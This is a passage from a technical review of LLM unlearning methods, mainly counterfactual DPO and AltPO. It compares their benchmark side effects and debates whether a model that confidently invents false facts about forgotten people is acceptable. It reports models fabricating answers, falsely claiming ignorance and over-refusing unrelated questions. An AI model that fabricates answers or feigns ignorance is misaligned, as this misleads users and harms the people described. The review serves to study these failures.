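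The unlearning method affects how confident a model is in its false answers. Mekala and colleagues measured the probability that models assigned to their own answers about forgotten authors. NPO's answers, many of them nonsense, averaged 0.58. AltPO's averaged 0.87 when it was trained on one invented alternative per question, almost the same as the retrained model's 0.89. The average fell to 0.78 with five alternatives and 0.65 with ten. They regard a model that confidently repeats one invented answer as a source of misinformation, which is one reason they train on several. They suggest that developers could then filter out low-confidence answers. Developers would have to add that filter to the unlearned model, and without it a user who asks the same question twice may get two different false answers.

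### Would a retrained model guess?

Mekala and colleagues defend invention by comparing the unlearned model with the retrained one. They argue that a language model asked about people it has never encountered should still give plausible answers that fit the question, "even if those responses are hallucinated". On this view, an unlearned model that makes something up has not failed if the retrained model would do the same.

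The factual premise holds on TOFU. *A Closer Look at Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (Yuan, Pang and colleagues, 2024) examined a Llama 2 model fine-tuned on TOFU without the forgotten authors. GPT-4o judged 74% of the model's answers about those authors to be hallucinations. The model had never seen anything about Hsiao Yun-Hwa, but its answer described her father as a renowned makeup artist and her mother as a research scientist. That answer is as specific and as false as AltPO's, which gave her parents' occupations as actor and military officer.

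TOFU may exaggerate the tendency to guess. When the task is to forget a tenth of the authors, the retrained model is trained on 3,600 questions about the other 180. The answers are mostly definite statements, so it sees far more examples of answering than of declining. A commercial chatbot may have been trained to say when it doesn't have an answer, and a retrained version of it could well abstain when asked about someone absent from its training data.

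Evidence from other models is mixed. Gu and colleagues tested Zephyr-7B, a small open chatbot, on hazardous biology. Before any unlearning, it got 64.7% of multiple-choice questions right, so it evidently lacked the knowledge to answer many of them. But when they asked such questions without the options, it refused or expressed uncertainty only 1.85% of the time. This fell to 1.36% after RMU, so removing the knowledge did not make these responses more common. Jin and colleagues got a different result with their simplest baseline, which changed no parameters and just instructed Llama 3 to answer as if it had never known the person. Llama 3 usually replied that it was not familiar with the subject, although it still gave Buffett's correct birth year. This shows how Llama 3 responds when told to pretend, which may differ from how it would respond if the knowledge were missing.

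For a real person, the retrained model might still answer correctly. If a developer deletes one article about Buffett and retrains, the model will still learn his birth year from other texts. Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, argue that a correctly unlearned model should then give the right answer too, because the remaining data support it. They accept that removing information can cause hallucination and regard this as an expected result. In their view, requiring the model to abstain is a separate decision about how a product should behave.

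This supports only part of Mekala and colleagues' argument. A false guess does not prove that unlearning failed, because a retrained model might guess too. But that does not justify training a model to guess. The retrained model is a standard for judging whether the data still influence the unlearned model, not for how a model should answer questions about people it was not trained on. Yoon and colleagues also classify fine-tuning on counterfactual answers as knowledge editing rather than unlearning, arguing that it overwrites the model's behaviour without removing the data's influence.

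Guessing also differs from avoiding the truth. A retrained model asked whether an author has children would sometimes be right by luck, but a model trained too hard against the true answer might always be wrong. Anyone who knew about the training could then recover the truth by reversing the model's answer. AltPO's forget quality of 0.74 suggests that it did not cause this problem on TOFU as a whole. RWKU has no retrained model for comparison, so we can't tell from its scores whether DPO's answers about Buffett or Morissette are wrong more often than uninformed guesses would be.

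### Does nonsense reveal the removal?

Mekala and colleagues also argue that nonsensical answers reveal that information was removed. When they asked an NPO model what Hsiao Yun-Hwa's father did, it returned a string of broken words, which would stand out next to normal answers about other authors. A person's removal request may itself be sensitive, so the researchers want the unlearned model's answers to look like the retrained model's.

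They tested this with an automatic gibberish detector. For Llama-2-7B with a tenth of the authors forgotten, the detector's scores clearly separated NPO from the retrained model (a p-value of about 10⁻¹³) but did not separate AltPO from it (0.92). The result did not carry over to Llama-3.2-3B, where AltPO's p-value was 0.00003, so plausible alternatives don't guarantee that the text looks normal. The test also measures only whether the outputs differ, not whether an attacker could identify who had been removed.

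When the forgotten subject is famous, a fluent falsehood can reveal the removal as clearly as nonsense does. Many users could recognise that "Alanis Nashe" is wrong, and it is similarly suspicious when a model gives other investors' birth years correctly but misses Buffett's by ten years. Invention hides the removal best when the subject is obscure and the user can't check the answer, which is also when the user is most likely to believe it.

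Replying "I don't know" could hide the removal equally well if the model normally gives that reply about obscure people. A request for Hsiao Yun-Hwa's details would then get the same reply as a request about any other stranger. The privacy argument counts heavily against gibberish, but it counts against "I don't know" only when the model would otherwise have made up an answer.

*BLADE* (2026) describes a method that makes the model maximally uncertain about the forget set, which sometimes leads it to produce meaningless tokens. The paper argues that these are better than a plausible wrong answer, which may mislead users, because obvious nonsense shows them that the knowledge is missing. A developer could also convert the nonsense into a standard "I don't know" before the user sees it. Mekala and colleagues regard this sign of missing knowledge as a leak, whereas *BLADE* treats it as useful.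 Which view is right depends partly on what knowledge is being removed. A developer who removes knowledge of biological weapons has little reason to hide the removal, but someone who has asked a company to forget them may have good reason to want it hidden.

### Invention as dishonesty

Gu and colleagues approach the question from research on honesty in language models. That work asks whether a model can recognise the limits of its knowledge and whether it expresses what it knows consistently. They define honest unlearning by two requirements:

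1. On retained subjects, the model must remain as useful and as honest as before.
2. On the forget set, it must lose the targeted knowledge, acknowledge that it does not know, and keep to that position when a user asks again.

An answer about the forget set is dishonest under this definition if it confidently reconstructs the forgotten knowledge, fabricates a substitute, or expresses uncertainty that disappears after a rewording or a mild follow-up. Counterfactual DPO fails by design, since its preferred answers are fabricated substitutes. Gu and colleagues judge substitution methods in general the same way, citing *Who's Harry Potter?*, but they did not test counterfactual DPO.

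They argue from the user's point of view that "fabricated substitutes are more misleading than explicit uncertainty". They did not test this on users, but it is hard to dispute for factual questions. Someone who reads that Buffett was born in 1920 has no reason to look further, while someone who reads "I don't know" will look elsewhere. The word "dishonest" is more debatable, since the same output can have two causes. If the model has lost the year and guesses, it is bluffing. If the year is still in its parameters and training has merely taught it to say something else, the answer is closer to a lie.

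A refusal that claims ignorance can be false too, as Gu and colleagues' results show. In one experiment on a model with 8 billion parameters, refusal training raised the share of questions that the model declined from 5.9% to 15.0%. Its accuracy on multiple-choice questions barely changed, falling from 71.1% to 70.7%, so it could still answer questions on the subject. In another experiment, they removed the knowledge with RMU and then trained the model to refuse. It declined 63% of questions at first, but after a follow-up asking whether it was really sure, it still declined only 26% of all the questions. Phrasing refusal DPO's preferred answers as uncertainty would therefore not be enough to make the model's answers honest.

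The two groups disagree less than their language suggests. Mekala and colleagues told the automatic judge scoring their models' replies to give full marks to coherent refusals. When the task was to forget 1% of the authors, refusal DPO scored a perfect 1.00 and AltPO 0.83. Their measure therefore allows invented answers to score well but doesn't favour them over refusals. They also concede that their work leaves open the ideal behaviour, which might be to say "I don't know" about everything the model has forgotten, or to behave like a retrained model that may hallucinate. They propose that developers settle this in a further step, after the model has forgotten the sensitive facts.

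On that reading, invented answers keep the model coherent while it forgets, and developers could replace them with abstention before release. This depends on whether the model's tendency to invent answers is easy to undo, which the AltPO experiments did not test. If a developer releases the model without that step, users will judge its false answers as the product's answers.

### False details about people who ask for erasure

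Invention is hardest to defend when the target is a real person who has requested erasure under the General Data Protection Regulation. Article 5(1)(d) requires personal data to be accurate, and obliges organisations to take every reasonable step to erase or correct inaccurate data without delay. The regulation defines personal data as any information relating to an identifiable person, whether or not it is true. A developer who answers an erasure request with counterfactual DPO would therefore suppress some personal data and deliberately generate other personal data that are false. European regulators have already rejected a defence similar to the argument that a chatbot produces likely text and does not keep records of facts. In a 2024 report on ChatGPT, a task force of the European Data Protection Board observed that users are likely to take its output as accurate, and concluded that warning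 them of possible errors does not satisfy the accuracy principle.

Accidental fabrication has already led to complaints. In April 2024 the Austrian privacy group noyb complained that ChatGPT gave a wrong date of birth for a public figure and that OpenAI had declined to correct or erase it. In March 2025 it filed another complaint on behalf of a Norwegian man who ChatGPT had falsely said had murdered two of his children, in an account that also contained true details of his life. Neither case involved unlearning. A counterfactual unlearning method would produce such false statements on purpose, though presumably milder ones. Yuan and colleagues warn that hallucinated answers after unlearning could expose a developer to litigation. They also point out that if other people believe and repeat the false answers, the person who asked to be forgotten may have to disclose the true facts to correct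 them.

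## How much accuracy is lost on unrelated questions

In the main RWKU experiment, Jin and colleagues used counterfactual DPO to make Llama 3 forget a single famous person, and the model's score on general-knowledge questions fell by about half. They did this for 100 people, one at a time, and averaged the scores.

For questions about the target and about neighbouring subjects, they used ROUGE-L recall, the share of the correct answer's words that appear in the model's reply in the right order. For TriviaQA, they showed the model six worked examples and computed an F1 score, which also penalises superfluous words. For TruthfulQA, the model had to pick the one true answer from a list. All these scores run from 0 to 100. A good method lowers the score on the target and leaves the others alone. Training all of Llama 3's parameters gave these results, except in the RepE row, where no parameters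 changed:

| Method | Target | Neighbours | TriviaQA | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 79.6 | 90.7 | 53.5 | 36.8 |
| Counterfactual DPO | 41.9 | 55.2 | 25.8 | 31.5 |
| Gradient ascent | 41.9 | 79.0 | 52.5 | 35.9 |
| Gradient ascent on Wikipedia text | 41.4 | 68.1 | 41.9 | 37.8 |
| NPO | 26.2 | 72.6 | 41.2 | 34.9 |
| Fine-tuning on refusals | 33.1 | 67.4 | 59.3 | 34.9 |
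| RepE | 34.8 | 42.6 | 17.9 | 37.6 |

Counterfactual DPO and gradient ascent on the model's own biographies reached the same score on the target, so their side effects are easy to compare. The model lost 27.7 points on TriviaQA after DPO and 1.0 after gradient ascent. The losses were 35.5 and 11.7 points on neighbouring subjects, and 5.3 and 0.9 on TruthfulQA.

NPO, which does not reward invented answers, caused more forgetting than DPO and less than half the loss of accuracy on TriviaQA. Mekala and colleagues had found that suppressing the true answers accounted for nearly all of the forgetting of TOFU's fictitious authors. The RWKU scores are consistent with that finding for real people, and here the invented answers came with a large loss of accuracy on unrelated questions.

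The DPO model kept most of its general ability. Its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam across many academic subjects, fell from 65.7 to 64.1, and its score on a set of reasoning problems fell from 42.3 to 42.0. Its text became slightly more varied. It lost much more accuracy on questions where it had to produce a fact in its own words.

TriviaQA scores can also fall sharply without any invented training text. RepE, which steers the model by shifting its internal features while it answers, cut the TriviaQA score to 17.9, lower than DPO did, while TruthfulQA rose slightly. Gradient ascent lowered TriviaQA by 11.6 points when the researchers took the true text from Wikipedia, but by only 1.0 when they used the model's own biographies. The loss function is therefore only one of several causes of the damage.

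### LoRA and Phi-3

Counterfactual DPO did not lower the TriviaQA score in two other sets of runs from the same experiment. In one set, Jin and colleagues trained Llama 3 with LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which freezes the model's parameters and learns a small correction to some of its weight matrices. For a matrix $W$, LoRA learns two thin matrices $B$ and $A$ and uses $W + BA$, up to a scaling constant. If $W$ is 4,096 × 4,096 and the correction has rank 8, LoRA trains 65,536 numbers instead of about 16.8 million.

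| Method, with LoRA | Target | Neighbours | TriviaQA | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 79.6 | 90.7 | 53.5 | 36.8 |
| Counterfactual DPO | 69.5 | 85.6 | 55.5 | 34.5 |
| Gradient ascent | 61.3 | 85.3 | 52.8 | 36.6 |
| NPO | 69.7 | 86.7 | 54.0 | 36.0 |

After counterfactual DPO with LoRA, the TriviaQA score had risen by two points, but the model had barely forgotten the target. Its score on the target fell by 10 points instead of 38. NPO with LoRA caused about as little forgetting and about as little harm. It is unclear from these runs whether LoRA protects a model from the side effect or just trains it too weakly for the effect to appear.

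The other set of runs used Phi-3 Mini. Counterfactual DPO with full fine-tuning cut its score on the target from 51.8 to 26.6, while its TriviaQA score stayed at 15.1 and its TruthfulQA score fell only from 46.4 to 45.1. This is a weak counterexample to the claim that DPO always lowers factuality scores, because Phi-3's TriviaQA score started so low that it had little room to fall. Every method that changed the parameters left it between 15.0 and 15.4.

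Phi-3's score on neighbouring subjects fell by 18.2 points after counterfactual DPO, compared with 8.1 after gradient ascent and 7.0 after NPO, although both of those methods made the model forget more of the target.

### Changing only the preferred answer

Jin and colleagues ran DPO only with invented text as the preferred answer, so their scores can't separate the effect of that text from the effect of DPO itself. In 2026, Ye and colleagues compared refusal DPO with counterfactual DPO using RWKU+, their extension of the benchmark. The two methods differed only in the preferred answer. Both used the same loss, the same request to describe the target and the same kind of rejected answer, which was the starting model's own description.

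The researchers measured the side effect with HaluEval, a large collection of questions and answers that includes ChatGPT replies that people have checked for hallucinations. They report a "non-hallucination rate" between 0 and 1, where higher is better, though a model may be able to raise its score by refusing to answer. Their neighbour scores come from the same questions as RWKU's.

| Method | Llama 3: target | Llama 3: neighbours | Llama 3: HaluEval | Mistral: target | Mistral: neighbours | Mistral: HaluEval |
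|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 0.923 | 0.921 | 0.708 | 0.799 | 0.825 | 0.819 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.468 | 0.793 | 0.657 | 0.263 | 0.584 | 0.772 |
| NPO | 0.351 | 0.731 | 0.662 | 0.454 | 0.650 | 0.795 |
| Fine-tuning on refusals | 0.517 | 0.741 | 0.851 | 0.298 | 0.574 | 0.764 |
| Refusal DPO | 0.452 | 0.689 | 0.918 | 0.556 | 0.684 | 0.715 |
| Counterfactual DPO | 0.368 | 0.410 | 0.449 | 0.300 | 0.371 | 0.335 |
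| Fine-tuning on invented text | 0.624 | 0.532 | 0.382 | 0.651 | 0.590 | 0.706 |
| AltPO | 0.281 | 0.528 | 0.454 | 0.281 | 0.455 | 0.566 |

Llama 3 started at 0.708 on HaluEval and ended at 0.449 after counterfactual DPO, a loss of 0.259. It ended at 0.918 after refusal DPO. The gap of 0.469 between the two methods overstates the harm from invented answers, because refusal DPO raised the score well above its starting point. Ye and colleagues suspect that refusal DPO gained from over-refusal.

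The comparison is cleaner on Mistral because refusal DPO lowered its score too, by 0.104. DPO can evidently do some harm even when the preferred answer is "I don't know", which is an exception to Ye and colleagues' statement that suppression and refusal methods generally don't increase hallucination. Counterfactual DPO lowered the same model's score by 0.484, so switching from refusals to invented biographies accounts for 0.380 of that loss, or nearly four-fifths.

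The two preferred answers differ in length as well as truth. An invented biography is much longer than a refusal, so the model has more text to fit. The counterfactual runs also produced more forgetting, especially on Mistral, where the target score fell to 0.300 with invented answers and only to 0.556 with refusals. This greater forgetting might explain some of the extra accuracy lost on unrelated questions.

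That explanation is probably incomplete, because counterfactual DPO, which rewards invented answers, did far more damage than other methods that forgot about equally well. On Mistral, ordinary fine-tuning on refusals lowered the target score to 0.298 and counterfactual DPO lowered it to 0.300, but their HaluEval scores were 0.764 and 0.335. On Llama 3, NPO and counterfactual DPO reached 0.351 and 0.368 on the target. Their HaluEval scores were 0.662 and 0.449, and their neighbour scores were 0.731 and 0.410.

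Ye and colleagues used a single random seed, so small differences in the table may be due to chance, such as the 0.005 gap between AltPO and counterfactual DPO on Llama 3's HaluEval score. The gaps in the matched pairs are much larger and are in the same direction on both models.

### Plain fine-tuning on invented text

The effect can occur without preference training. Ye and colleagues also trained both models on invented passages with the ordinary next-word loss. Llama 3 then had its lowest HaluEval score, 0.382, although it forgot less about the target than with any other method.

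The order reversed on Mistral, where plain fine-tuning lowered HaluEval to 0.706, slightly below refusal DPO's 0.715, while counterfactual DPO lowered it to 0.335. The worst results on both models involved invented text, but the loss function can make a large difference to how much harm that text does.

Plain fine-tuning lowered TriviaQA scores less than DPO did. Ye and colleagues report a score of 47.5 out of 100 for Llama 3 after a separate training run on invented passages. They don't report a starting score, but Jin and colleagues measured 53.5 for the same model, using the same metric and number of worked examples. This suggests a loss of about 6 points, compared with almost 28 in the original DPO experiment. A model trained on invented text may do much worse on HaluEval but only slightly worse on TriviaQA, though this comparison is rough because the two scores come from different training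 runs.

Ye and colleagues' experiment supports Jin and colleagues' finding of damage outside the unlearning target. It doesn't reproduce the fall from 53.5 to 25.8 because Ye and colleagues do not report TriviaQA results for counterfactual DPO.

### AltPO and the missing retain loss

AltPO lowered HaluEval scores by about 0.25 on both models. It made them forget the target more thoroughly than counterfactual DPO did and preserved more of the neighbouring knowledge, but their HaluEval scores were far below those with NPO.

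These runs may not be a fair test of AltPO. Mekala and colleagues rely on a retain loss to keep the model from inventing answers outside the forget set. Ye and colleagues describe their version as DPO on questions with several alternative answers, and they don't mention a retain loss. RWKU doesn't supply a retain corpus, so they would have had to add one. If they left out the retain loss, their result shows what AltPO's invented answers do without it, and the full method might do better. The result would still matter to a developer who has no suitable retain set.

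Ye and colleagues used LoRA with rank 8 in all of these runs, and counterfactual DPO still cut Llama 3's target score from 0.923 to 0.368 and its neighbour score from 0.921 to 0.410. LoRA therefore doesn't prevent the damage. The original LoRA run more likely scored well on TriviaQA because the training had changed little about the model, including what it said about the target.

### Damage per unit of forgetting

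A method that forgets more will usually damage more, so Ye and colleagues divide the damage by the forgetting. Write $\Delta_f$ for the fall in the score on the target, $\Delta_r$ for the fall in the score on neighbouring subjects and $\Delta_h$ for the fall in the HaluEval score. Their two measures are

$$\text{Retain Cost} = \frac{\Delta_r}{\Delta_f}, \qquad \text{Hallucination Cost} = \frac{\Delta_h}{\Delta_f}.$$

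A Retain Cost of 0.5 means the model lost half a point on neighbouring subjects for each point it lost on the target. A negative Hallucination Cost means the HaluEval score improved.

Counterfactual DPO on Llama 3 serves as an example. The target score fell by 0.923 − 0.368 = 0.555 and the neighbour score by 0.921 − 0.410 = 0.511, which gives a Retain Cost of 0.92. HaluEval fell by 0.259, which gives a Hallucination Cost of 0.467. The same calculation from the printed scores gives these values for all the methods:

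| Method | Retain Cost, Llama 3 | Retain Cost, Mistral | Hallucination Cost, Llama 3 | Hallucination Cost, Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 0.28 | 0.45 | 0.11 | 0.09 |
| NPO | 0.33 | 0.51 | 0.08 | 0.07 |
| Fine-tuning on refusals | 0.44 | 0.50 | −0.35 | 0.11 |
| Refusal DPO | 0.49 | 0.58 | −0.45 | 0.43 |
| Counterfactual DPO | 0.92 | 0.91 | 0.47 | 0.97 |
| Fine-tuning on invented text | 1.30 | 1.59 | 1.09 | 0.76 |
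| AltPO | 0.61 | 0.71 | 0.40 | 0.49 |

Three of Ye and colleagues' printed ratios differ noticeably from these. For Llama 3, they give counterfactual DPO a Hallucination Cost of 0.499 instead of 0.467, and plain fine-tuning 1.235 instead of 1.090. They also give refusal DPO a Retain Cost of 0.54, but the ratio calculated from the scores is 0.49. The corrections are small and do not change the ranking. The methods that use invented answers have the three highest costs in every column, although on Mistral refusal DPO's Hallucination Cost of 0.43 is close to AltPO's 0.49.

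The ratios can mislead when a method causes very little forgetting, because the divisor is then small. Plain fine-tuning and refusal DPO lowered Mistral's HaluEval score by similar amounts, 0.113 and 0.104, but their Hallucination Costs are 0.76 and 0.43, mainly because plain fine-tuning caused less forgetting. Comparing methods by ratio also means assuming that damage grows in proportion to forgetting, but removing the last facts might do the most damage. The matched pairs are better evidence because they don't depend on this assumption.

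Retain Cost is still useful for comparing the two experiments because their raw scores are at different levels. Although both use RWKU questions, Llama 3 starts at 79.6 out of 100 on the target in one and 0.923 out of 1 in the other. Using Jin and colleagues' full fine-tuning scores for Llama 3, Retain Cost is 0.31 for gradient ascent, 0.34 for NPO and 0.94 for counterfactual DPO. The corresponding values from Ye and colleagues are 0.28, 0.33 and 0.92. For Phi-3, the original scores give 0.27, 0.25 and 0.72.

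Two groups trained Llama 3 in different ways, and both found that counterfactual DPO did about three times as much damage to neighbouring subjects, per point forgotten, as gradient ascent or NPO. Their close agreement is the best evidence of replication, although the groups were not fully independent because the later one built on the earlier one's code.

### Other reruns of RWKU

Singh, Müller and colleagues (2025) also ran DPO on RWKU in *Unlearning That Lasts*, making Phi-3 Mini forget ten people at once. They used another language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, to judge whether each answer was correct, which avoids the faults of counting shared words.

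Before unlearning, Phi-3 correctly answered 59.6% of the retained fill-in-the-blank items and 60.8% of the retained questions. DPO cut these figures to 34.0% and 24.4%, and NPO cut them to 38.8% and 38.0%. DPO also damaged the model's ordinary replies. When a judge compared each unlearned model's replies with the starting model's, DPO's win rate was 0.20 and NPO's was 0.48, where 0.5 would mean equal quality.

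DPO forgot more than NPO, so some of this difference is the usual trade-off between forgetting and retention. With the two question types weighted equally, DPO lost 0.78 points on retained questions per point forgotten, and NPO lost 0.68. These ratios aren't comparable with Retain Cost because Singh and colleagues scored forgetting more strictly, counting a fact as forgotten only if the model failed every rewording of the question.

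What this result implies about fabrication depends on which preferred answers were used in training. RWKU comes with invented biographies for DPO, and if the experiment used those, it would extend the finding to ten targets at once. If it used refusals, over-refusal could explain much of the fall in accuracy, since the judge would mark "I don't know" as incorrect.

DPO did less harm than NPO in the same group's other experiment. The researchers trained Llama-3.2-3B to forget little-known details of five historical subjects, such as the Cod Wars between Britain and Iceland. Accuracy on retained questions fell from 60.1% to 54.3% with DPO and to 44.8% with NPO. But DPO left 32% of the target facts recoverable, compared with 6% for NPO, so its milder side effects are partly due to weaker forgetting.

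*GONE* (2026) probably reprints the original LoRA result rather than replicating it. It lists a TriviaQA score of 55.5 for DPO with LoRA on RWKU, and every score in that row matches the original experiment to the first decimal place. A new training run would be very unlikely to produce identical scores.

### Large losses without invented answers

Ye, Zhang and Wu (2025) report in *LLM Unlearning Should Be Form-Independent* that refusal DPO also significantly lowered TriviaQA scores, but had little effect on MMLU and TruthfulQA, which they ran as multiple-choice tests. They measured the probability that Llama 3 gave to correct answers about subjects it was not meant to forget. This probability fell from 58.9% to 39.4% when the model had to answer freely, but only from 60.7% to 60.0% when it had to choose an option.

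They read some of the outputs and found that the model sometimes refused questions unrelated to the target. Over-refusal would therefore lower the TriviaQA score while leaving the MMLU score stable, and counterfactual DPO produced much the same pattern in the original RWKU experiment. One difference is that counterfactual DPO also lowered Llama 3's TruthfulQA score by 5.3 points. On that test the model picks from a list, so it can't lose marks by declining to answer. This is slight evidence against over-refusal as the explanation for counterfactual DPO's results, but it doesn't establish fabrication, since fine-tuning on refusals also lowered the score, by 1.9 points.

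Ordinary fine-tuning on refusals has had inconsistent effects on TriviaQA scores. Jin and colleagues found that it raised Llama 3's score from 53.5 to 59.3, while Ye, Zhang and Wu found that it lowered the same model's score. The two groups may have trained for different lengths of time or on different refusals.

NPO can do as much damage as counterfactual DPO if it trains on different text. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Anchors to Supervision*, used NPO with LoRA to make Llama-2-7B forget eight of the people in RWKU, and compared several ways of writing the forget set. These scores run from 0 to 1:

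| Forget set for NPO | Target | Neighbours | TriviaQA | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 0.678 | 0.690 | 0.406 | 0.288 |
| RWKU's own | 0.640 | 0.651 | 0.405 | 0.293 |
| ELUDe: questions GPT-4o wrote from Wikipedia | 0.369 | 0.453 | 0.153 | 0.353 |
| MAGE: questions from the model's own memories | 0.330 | 0.404 | 0.166 | 0.330 |

NPO on RWKU's own forget set left the TriviaQA score almost unchanged, but it removed little of the model's knowledge of the target. With either set of short questions and answers, NPO removed far more of that knowledge and lowered the TriviaQA score by about 60%. Counterfactual DPO had lowered Llama 3's score by about 52%. NPO does not reward any replacement answer, so rewarding invented answers can't be the cause of its drop in accuracy.

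The Retain Costs from these scores are 0.76 for ELUDe and 0.82 for MAGE, much closer to counterfactual DPO's 0.92 on Llama 3 than to NPO's 0.33. With RWKU's own forget set, the model lost only 0.038 on neighbouring subjects, but the ratio is 1.01 because it forgot equally little. A method's Retain Cost therefore depends heavily on the model and the training text, and comparing losses is informative only when both are held constant. Ye and colleagues used the same model and training text for their two versions of DPO, apart from the preferred answer, so that comparison is stronger evidence than the fall on TriviaQA.

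TruthfulQA scores rose in some of these experiments and fell in others. NPO raised them in Li and colleagues' runs even as TriviaQA scores collapsed, and RepE also raised them in the original experiment. Counterfactual DPO on Llama 3 lowered scores on both benchmarks. Losing facts alone might not make a model more likely to choose common misconceptions, so the difference may reflect a separate effect of training on falsehoods. But the changes are only a few points and come from different models.

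### Famous and obscure targets

RWKU's targets are all famous, so its scores may be worse than those for a typical privacy request. In *The Silence of the Facts*, Borisiuk, Savchenko and colleagues (2026) sorted 11,600 questions by how many people view their subject's Wikipedia page. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 (8 billion parameters) on all the questions, then used gradient ascent to remove either the most popular tenth or the least popular tenth.

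The model's ROUGE-L score on retained questions was 41% after unlearning the popular facts and 87% after unlearning the rare ones. The gap was wider for retained questions that shared a subject with the unlearned ones, where the scores were 32% and 84%. The effect of popularity grew with model size across Llama models from 1 to 8 billion parameters.

The pattern did not hold for Gemma 7B, where removing rare facts did more damage. Gradient ascent hardly removed the popular facts, lowering the score on them from 0.91 to 0.85, and the score on retained knowledge stayed at 0.50. It removed rare facts more effectively, and the score on retained knowledge fell to 0.40. Removing popular facts may therefore cause more damage only when the training is strong enough to remove them.

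A private person who asks for erasure is closer to the rare end of this scale than to Stephen King. If counterfactual DPO behaves as gradient ascent did on Llama, unlearning such a person would reduce accuracy on unrelated questions less than the RWKU scores suggest. Borisiuk and colleagues tested NPO, RMU, and gradient ascent with and without a retain loss, but no method that, like counterfactual DPO, trains on invented answers.

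## Why training on one subject may damage others

Using counterfactual DPO to make a model forget Stephen King may also cause it to give wrong answers about other novelists and general knowledge. Ye and colleagues offer two explanations. The invented texts about King may contradict one another, so that training pushes the parameters in conflicting directions and disturbs whatever else they store. Training on falsehoods may also teach the model to invent answers in general. A more ordinary possibility is interference, in which any new statements about King, true or false, disturb what the model has stored about similar people.

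These explanations predict different results. If contradictions cause the damage, a developer could avoid it by training on a single consistent false biography. If the model has learned a habit of inventing facts, it should retain what it learned about other novelists but invent more often when users ask about people who don't exist. If interference is the cause, the model should have trouble recalling facts about other people, especially those similar to King, but should be no more likely to invent facts about people who don't exist.

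Ye and colleagues tested the effect of contradictions during unlearning. But most of the evidence on interference and habit comes from ordinary fine-tuning, so applying it to counterfactual DPO is an inference.

### Contradictory inventions

In RWKU, the starting model writes each false biography separately, so one may have King born in Beijing and another in Tokyo. Ye and colleagues call this knowledge conflict. The term also covers indirect inconsistencies. For example, if one text changes King's father and another changes his grandfather, the resulting family may be impossible. *CiPO* (2026), an unlearning method for reasoning models, has the same problem. It generates each false answer with a prompt that contains one question and its original answer. The instructions call for a plausible answer that changes every fact, but not for consistency with the other false answers.

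To measure conflict, Ye and colleagues compared the loss gradients of different passages. The cosine similarity of two gradients $g_1$ and $g_2$ is

$$\cos(g_1, g_2) = \frac{g_1 \cdot g_2}{\|g_1\|\,\|g_2\|}.$$

It is 1 if the two passages pull the model in the same direction, 0 if the directions are perpendicular, and −1 if they are opposite.

Suppose a model is completing "King was born in" and only three cities are possible. One passage says Beijing and another says Tokyo. Each passage raises the score of its own city and lowers the scores of the other two, by amounts that depend on the current probabilities. For these scores, the similarity of the two gradients changes as training proceeds:

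| Portland (true) | Beijing | Tokyo | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.32 |
| 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.4 | −0.79 |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −1 |

At first the passages have mostly the same effect, because both make Portland less likely. Once Portland has lost most of its probability, they conflict over which false city should replace it. In this simple case the conflict may do little harm, because the model settles on roughly equal probabilities for Beijing and Tokyo, which is close to what AltPO aims for when it trains on several incompatible answers. Ye and colleagues worry about the effect on the rest of the model. They cite earlier research in which opposing gradients made training unstable and moved parameters further than necessary, so that models forgot other things.

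In an experiment on Llama 3 with LoRA, nearly half of the pairs of invented passages about a person had opposing gradients, compared with fewer than 10% of the pairs of true passages. The gradients were measured after 100 warm-up steps on other invented passages about the same person, which may have exaggerated the contrast. The warm-up had just taught the model false facts, so the true passages would all have pulled it back towards the same truth. The experiment also used the ordinary next-word loss. In counterfactual DPO, every training pair also pushes the model away from a true biography, and this shared push should make the gradients more alike.

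They then built a consistent set of false passages in three stages:

1. They extracted facts such as the person's birth date, birthplace, education and family relationships from a biography.
2. They had a language model replace these with false values that fit together. If the new birthplace is Beijing, for example, the country must be China.
3. They had a language model write 500 varied passages from this false profile, used text matching to check each passage against it, and regenerated any that failed.

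The mean cosine similarity rose to 0.694, with almost no opposing pairs. To find out whether this helped, they trained Llama 3 on six mixtures of consistent and unconstrained passages:

| Share of consistent passages | Target | Neighbours | MMLU | TruthfulQA | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.488 | 0.572 | 0.634 | 0.510 | 0.475 |
| 25% | 0.479 | 0.562 | 0.630 | 0.508 | 0.484 |
| 50% | 0.502 | 0.577 | 0.629 | 0.503 | 0.476 |
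| 75% | 0.525 | 0.616 | 0.625 | 0.503 | 0.482 |
| 90% | 0.509 | 0.634 | 0.629 | 0.508 | 0.478 |
| 100% | 0.376 | 0.566 | 0.623 | 0.513 | 0.441 |

Fully consistent passages made the model forget the target more thoroughly, but they did not protect its other knowledge. Llama 3 scored 0.921 on neighbouring subjects before unlearning in the main experiment. After unlearning, it scored 0.566 with fully consistent passages and 0.572 with none. TriviaQA and MMLU scores were lowest with fully consistent passages. If the starting scores from the main experiment also apply here, Retain Cost fell from 0.80 to 0.65, but only because the model forgot more of the target, and 0.65 is still about twice NPO's Retain Cost on the same model.

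The target score barely changed until the last contradictory passages were gone. Ye and colleagues conclude that even a small share of such passages can spoil the unlearning. They may be right, but a jump between two neighbouring mixtures is weak evidence for a threshold when the experiment used only one random seed.

They report no HaluEval scores for these mixtures, so the experiment doesn't show whether contradictions contribute to hallucination spillover, the side effect that most needs explaining. TruthfulQA scores, the nearest substitute in the table, stayed between 0.503 and 0.513 throughout.

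AltPO's results are also evidence that contradictions are not the main cause of the damage. AltPO trains on incompatible answers by design, yet it had a lower Retain Cost than counterfactual DPO on both Llama 3 and Mistral. The comparison is imperfect because AltPO uses short answers to questions, while counterfactual DPO uses biographies.

### Interference from new facts

Learning new facts can make a model get old ones wrong, even when the new facts are true. In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (2024), Gekhman, Yona and colleagues trained Google's PaLM 2-S on sets of 6,142 questions with correct answers, and varied how many of the answers were new to it. To find out what the model already knew, they collected 170 of its answers to each question, using ten different sets of worked examples, and classed a fact as unknown if none of the answers was correct.

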